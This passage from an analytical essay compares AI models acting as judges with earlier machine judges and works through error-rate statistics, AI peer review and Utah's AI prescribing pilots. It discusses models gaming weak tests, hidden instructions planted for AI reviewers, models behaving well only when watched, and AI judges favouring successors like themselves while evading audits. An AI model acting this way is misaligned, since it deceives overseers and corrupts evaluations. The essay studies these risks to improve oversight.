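| Agreed aims | Profit for lenders; fairness disputed | Avoiding a crash; the pilot's share of control disputed | Winning | Disputed | Clear for some tasks, disputed for others |
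| Scope | Falling behind on a loan | A few measured quantities | One game | Rearrest or reconviction | Often any text or conduct |
| Adaptation by the judged party | Some, by paying bills on time | Pilots learn to rely on the limits | Players learn to imitate engines | Little; nobody can change their age or past | Constant, because training raises the score |
| Owner of the judge | Lenders and scoring companies | Manufacturer | Anyone can run one | States and private companies | Usually the developer of the judged model |
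| Override | Officers, often under review | None in normal operation | Players, freely | Judges, freely | Developers, but seldom case by case |
| Reasons and appeal | Main reasons; other lenders | Investigation after an accident | Anyone can test the engine's line | Judge's reasons and a higher court | Sometimes written reasons; usually no appeal |

Feedback has to be independent of the judge as well as quick. Checkmate ends a game however the engine evaluated the position, but an engine that grades players may partly reward them for playing like it, as critics of the Crafty study complained. Developers who use a second model to check the first have a similar problem. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the standard formula for the variance of an average, nine judges are equivalent to two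 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.44.

None of the main cases is a good precedent for judging a party that constantly adapts, but taxation comes closer. Porter describes how tax accountants find and stretch loopholes, the authorities issue new regulations to close them, and the accountants then look for loopholes in the new regulations. This has gone on for generations without producing a final set of rules. An AI model in training may find loopholes much faster, and it can do so without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the judge rewards.

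Ownership matters because a developer can choose both the model and its judge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports of AI surpassing human experts and finds that companies graded many of the most striking results themselves. One exception was Google DeepMind's officially certified gold-medal score on new problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Credit-scoring firms and aircraft manufacturers also had a stake in their own products, but lenders could measure their losses and regulators could ground an aircraft.

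An override is useful only while someone has the skill and information to use it. The crews of the 737 MAX lacked these when MCAS pushed the nose down. Skill may also fade. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun routinely using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterward. The patients in the two periods also differed, so the study is only weak evidence that the doctors had lost skill. A developer who stops reading a model's answers could similarly lose the ability to judge them.

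A lender's stated reasons for refusing a loan come from the same arithmetic as the score, but an AI judge can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its mark. In every case in the table, appeals are also better at catching wrong refusals than wrong approvals. A borrower who wrongly gets a loan, for example, will not complain. With AI judges, wrong approvals are usually the more dangerous mistake, and no one has much reason to appeal against an undeserved high mark.

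### Three tasks for an AI judge

Suppose a developer asks an AI judge whether a piece of code will pass its tests, which run parts of the program and compare the results with those a programmer specified. Running the tests shows whether the judge was right, often within seconds, and anyone can repeat them. Everyone agrees what passing means, and the judge's opinion doesn't affect the result. In these respects the task resembles judging a chess move and then playing out the game, except that the answer comes sooner.

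Judging code by tests also has a weakness that KataGo's opponents found in Go. A model under pressure to pass may write code that satisfies the tests without doing the job. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that weak tests and leaked solutions had inflated success rates several times over on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks. Running the tests establishes whether the code passes, but someone still has to judge whether the tests were good.

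Feedback is much poorer when the judge has to decide whether an answer is helpful. Someone who asks how to treat a sore back can say at once whether they liked the answer. They may not learn whether it helped until weeks later, or ever, because the back might have recovered anyway. They also never learn what would have happened with the answer the judge ranked second. People want different things too, so some would find a thorough answer a waste of time. The experts and online workers who rated the same summaries hardly agreed.

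When AI judges assess whether an answer helps, feedback is partial, as in lending, and the aims are somewhat mixed, as in sentencing. Developers can reduce these problems by asking a narrower question. For example, a company that uses a model to answer customers could check whether they came back with the same problem within a week, although that would not measure everything people mean by help.

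The hardest of the three tasks is deciding whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose the judge calls a model aligned, the developer releases it, and it behaves well for a year. The model may be aligned, it may not yet have met a situation where its aims would lead it to misbehave, or it may have behaved well because it expected someone to be watching. If the judge calls the model misaligned, the developer will retrain it or hold it back, and nobody will learn what it would have done.

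The clearest feedback on an AI judge comes when a model it has cleared does something seriously wrong, which is the event the judge was supposed to prevent. Bail decisions are easier to check, because a court that releases a defendant before trial learns within months whether that person came back. A year of good behaviour from an AI model provides much less evidence about whether the judge was right to clear it.

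Researchers can create some feedback by training a fault into a model and testing whether the judge finds it. Højmark and colleagues similarly built known differences into copies of o3. Such tests can expose a bad judge, but passing them is weaker evidence that a judge is good, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed.

### How many correct verdicts are enough?

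Even where someone can check the verdicts, ruling out rare mistakes takes a surprisingly large number of them. Suppose a judge makes mistakes at a rate p, independently from case to case. The chance that n checked verdicts contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest error rate that remains plausible by setting this chance to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
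- For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 checked verdicts without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, one needs 3/0.0001, or about 30,000, checked verdicts without a mistake. If the checks find one mistake, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

A computer can run 30,000 short sets of software tests overnight. A person who spends five minutes grading each of 30,000 answers would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If an expert took one day to complete each investigation for misalignment, 30,000 investigations would take about 120 working years, and the expert might still not know the right answer.

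The overall error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter, such as clearing a misaligned model. If one model in 1,000 is misaligned, a judge that cleared every model without examining it would be right 99.9% of the time. A sample of 30,000 models would contain only about 30 misaligned ones, and a judge that caught all 30 could still plausibly miss up to one in ten misaligned models in general.

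The rule also assumes that the checked cases are a random sample of those the judge will face. A model that searches for the judge's weak spots breaks this assumption, as the ring attacks on KataGo did. For mathematical proofs and some code, a proof checker avoids the problem.

### A judge with a stake in its verdict

The older handovers are worth learning from because many of their problems do not depend on how the judge works. Selective labels and the conflict between rival measures of fairness, for example, affect a language model as much as a scorecard. Some of these fields also have decades of records on what happened after people accepted the machine, while AI judges have no such records.

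There are few precedents, and people can easily choose the ones that suit their argument. A supporter of AI judges can cite chess, while a critic can cite sentencing. Comparing features reduces this problem, because one can ask whether a task has quick, independent feedback without first deciding which precedent it resembles.

A deeper objection is that an AI judge might have a stake in its verdict, unlike a credit score or a chess engine. Anicker observes that people say an engine "wants" to win without believing that winning matters to it. A scorecard gives an applicant the same score whether or not an auditor is watching. An AI judge has a stake here if it acts to bring about some result that its verdicts can affect, even if it has no feelings. For example, it might favour models that resemble it, or approve training that preserves its own tendencies in a successor.

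Such a judge would make most of its mistakes in cases where it had something to gain, and could stop making them whenever it recognised an audit. Even 30,000 correct verdicts under audit would then be poor evidence of how it judges at other times, a problem with no precedent in the history of scorecards or chess engines.

The best reply is that the human experts in these histories often had a stake too. Judges worried about being blamed for the people they released. Porter points out that an outside accountant is badly placed to announce that a client is close to bankruptcy. Societies manage such conflicts by requiring disclosure, bringing in independent auditors and allowing appeals. The way people supervised experts in the older cases may therefore be more instructive for AI judges than the way they tested machines.

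The comparison with accountants is limited because an investor can find out who pays an accountant, but a model's stake in the outcome might come from training that nobody fully understands. A thousand copies of one model would also share exactly the same interest, which accountants at rival firms seldom do. Using judges from several companies would probably help only partly.

It is also unclear whether present AI judges have stakes of this kind. Højmark and colleagues showed that training can make a model tailor its behaviour to its grader, but the model in their experiment was being graded, not judging. Developers can test for a stake directly by giving a judge the same answer several times and changing only what it is told about the author or the consequences of the verdict. If the mark changes, something other than the answer is affecting it. An unchanged mark would be weaker evidence,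 because a judge that detected the test could keep its marks consistent despite having a stake.

### Degrees of authority in peer review

Scientific peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, already gives AI systems varying degrees of authority. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on the subject. Some systems give individual reviewers advice they can ignore. The AI conference AAAI-26 went further, running a large pilot that made AI reviews part of its official process. Researchers have also developed systems that score papers or help decide whether to accept them.

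An official AI review can influence a decision even when people make the final call, because a committee with the review on file may feel obliged to explain why it disagrees. A reviewer who privately asks a model for comments can discard them without explanation. Chess commentators came under similar pressure to explain disagreement once the engine's evaluation bar appeared beside the board.

As in the earlier handovers, volume explains much of the shift to machine judges. AI makes papers quicker to write and revise, so submissions can grow faster than the supply of people to review them. Authors have also begun to adapt, and researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. In controlled studies, researchers have changed these reviewers' judgments without improving the scientific evidence.

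Even without a hidden instruction, an author can gain an advantage by trying many versions of a paper on an AI reviewer and submitting the one with the highest mark. Suppose the reviewer marks papers out of ten, and its marks for equally good versions of one paper vary with a standard deviation of half a point. An author who tries 20 versions will gain about 0.9 points on average, although the research is the same. A test of the reviewer on ordinary papers would not reveal this, so Wang and colleagues warn that fixed tests can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers will be once authors can query them.

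In the experiments, a higher mark for the same research may mean that the author explained it more clearly, and a changed mark does not show that a conference would have changed its decision. Conferences have responded with rules on the use of AI, limits on submissions and tools for detecting abuse. There is much less evidence on how authors have adapted to these measures.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

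Utah is trying a more gradual transfer of authority in medicine. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out how physicians' review loosens:

- **First 100 patients:** two physicians must independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
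- **Up to 500 patients:** the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- **Later patients:** a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

In the first stage, the AI's verdict is advisory. In the second, it takes effect unless a physician later intervenes, and the patient may have started treatment by then. In the third, most prescriptions take effect without a physician ever seeing them. To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

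Meeting the first target for harm can establish little. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The physicians also start from a prescription the AI has already written, which they may find easier to approve than to reach on their own.

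These small numbers would be alarming for a dangerous drug but are easier to defend for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Patients have weekly check-ins and can see whether their skin is improving, so feedback is quicker than in much of medicine. Clinicians take over when a patient isn't improving or needs something other than a cream.

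The monthly sample is the weakest part of the design. Suppose the AI makes a harmful mistake in two of 2,000 prescriptions in a month. A random 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect makes up for much of this, but it would miss a harm that the patient didn't notice or didn't connect with the treatment.

An earlier Utah pilot met the kind of resistance that Porter's history suggests a strong profession would put up. In January 2026 the state agreed to let a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The head of the state's AI office told KSL that members of the licensing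 board had helped develop the acne pilot.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the first five months of results, while physicians were still reviewing the renewals. The system's decisions had generally matched the physicians', but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has since begun an independent review.

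Responsibility for mistakes is also in dispute. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complained to the state that licensed clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. If that is right, a physician who reviews one prescription in ten could be liable for mistakes in the other nine, which the system decides alone.

Nolla hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control. Fadul also sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. A good record on acne would be weak evidence for any of these uses, just as approving a line-calling system for hard courts does not approve it for clay. An untreated infection can become dangerous within days, and a contraceptive pill can in rare cases cause a blood clot, which a trial of 500 patients would probably miss.
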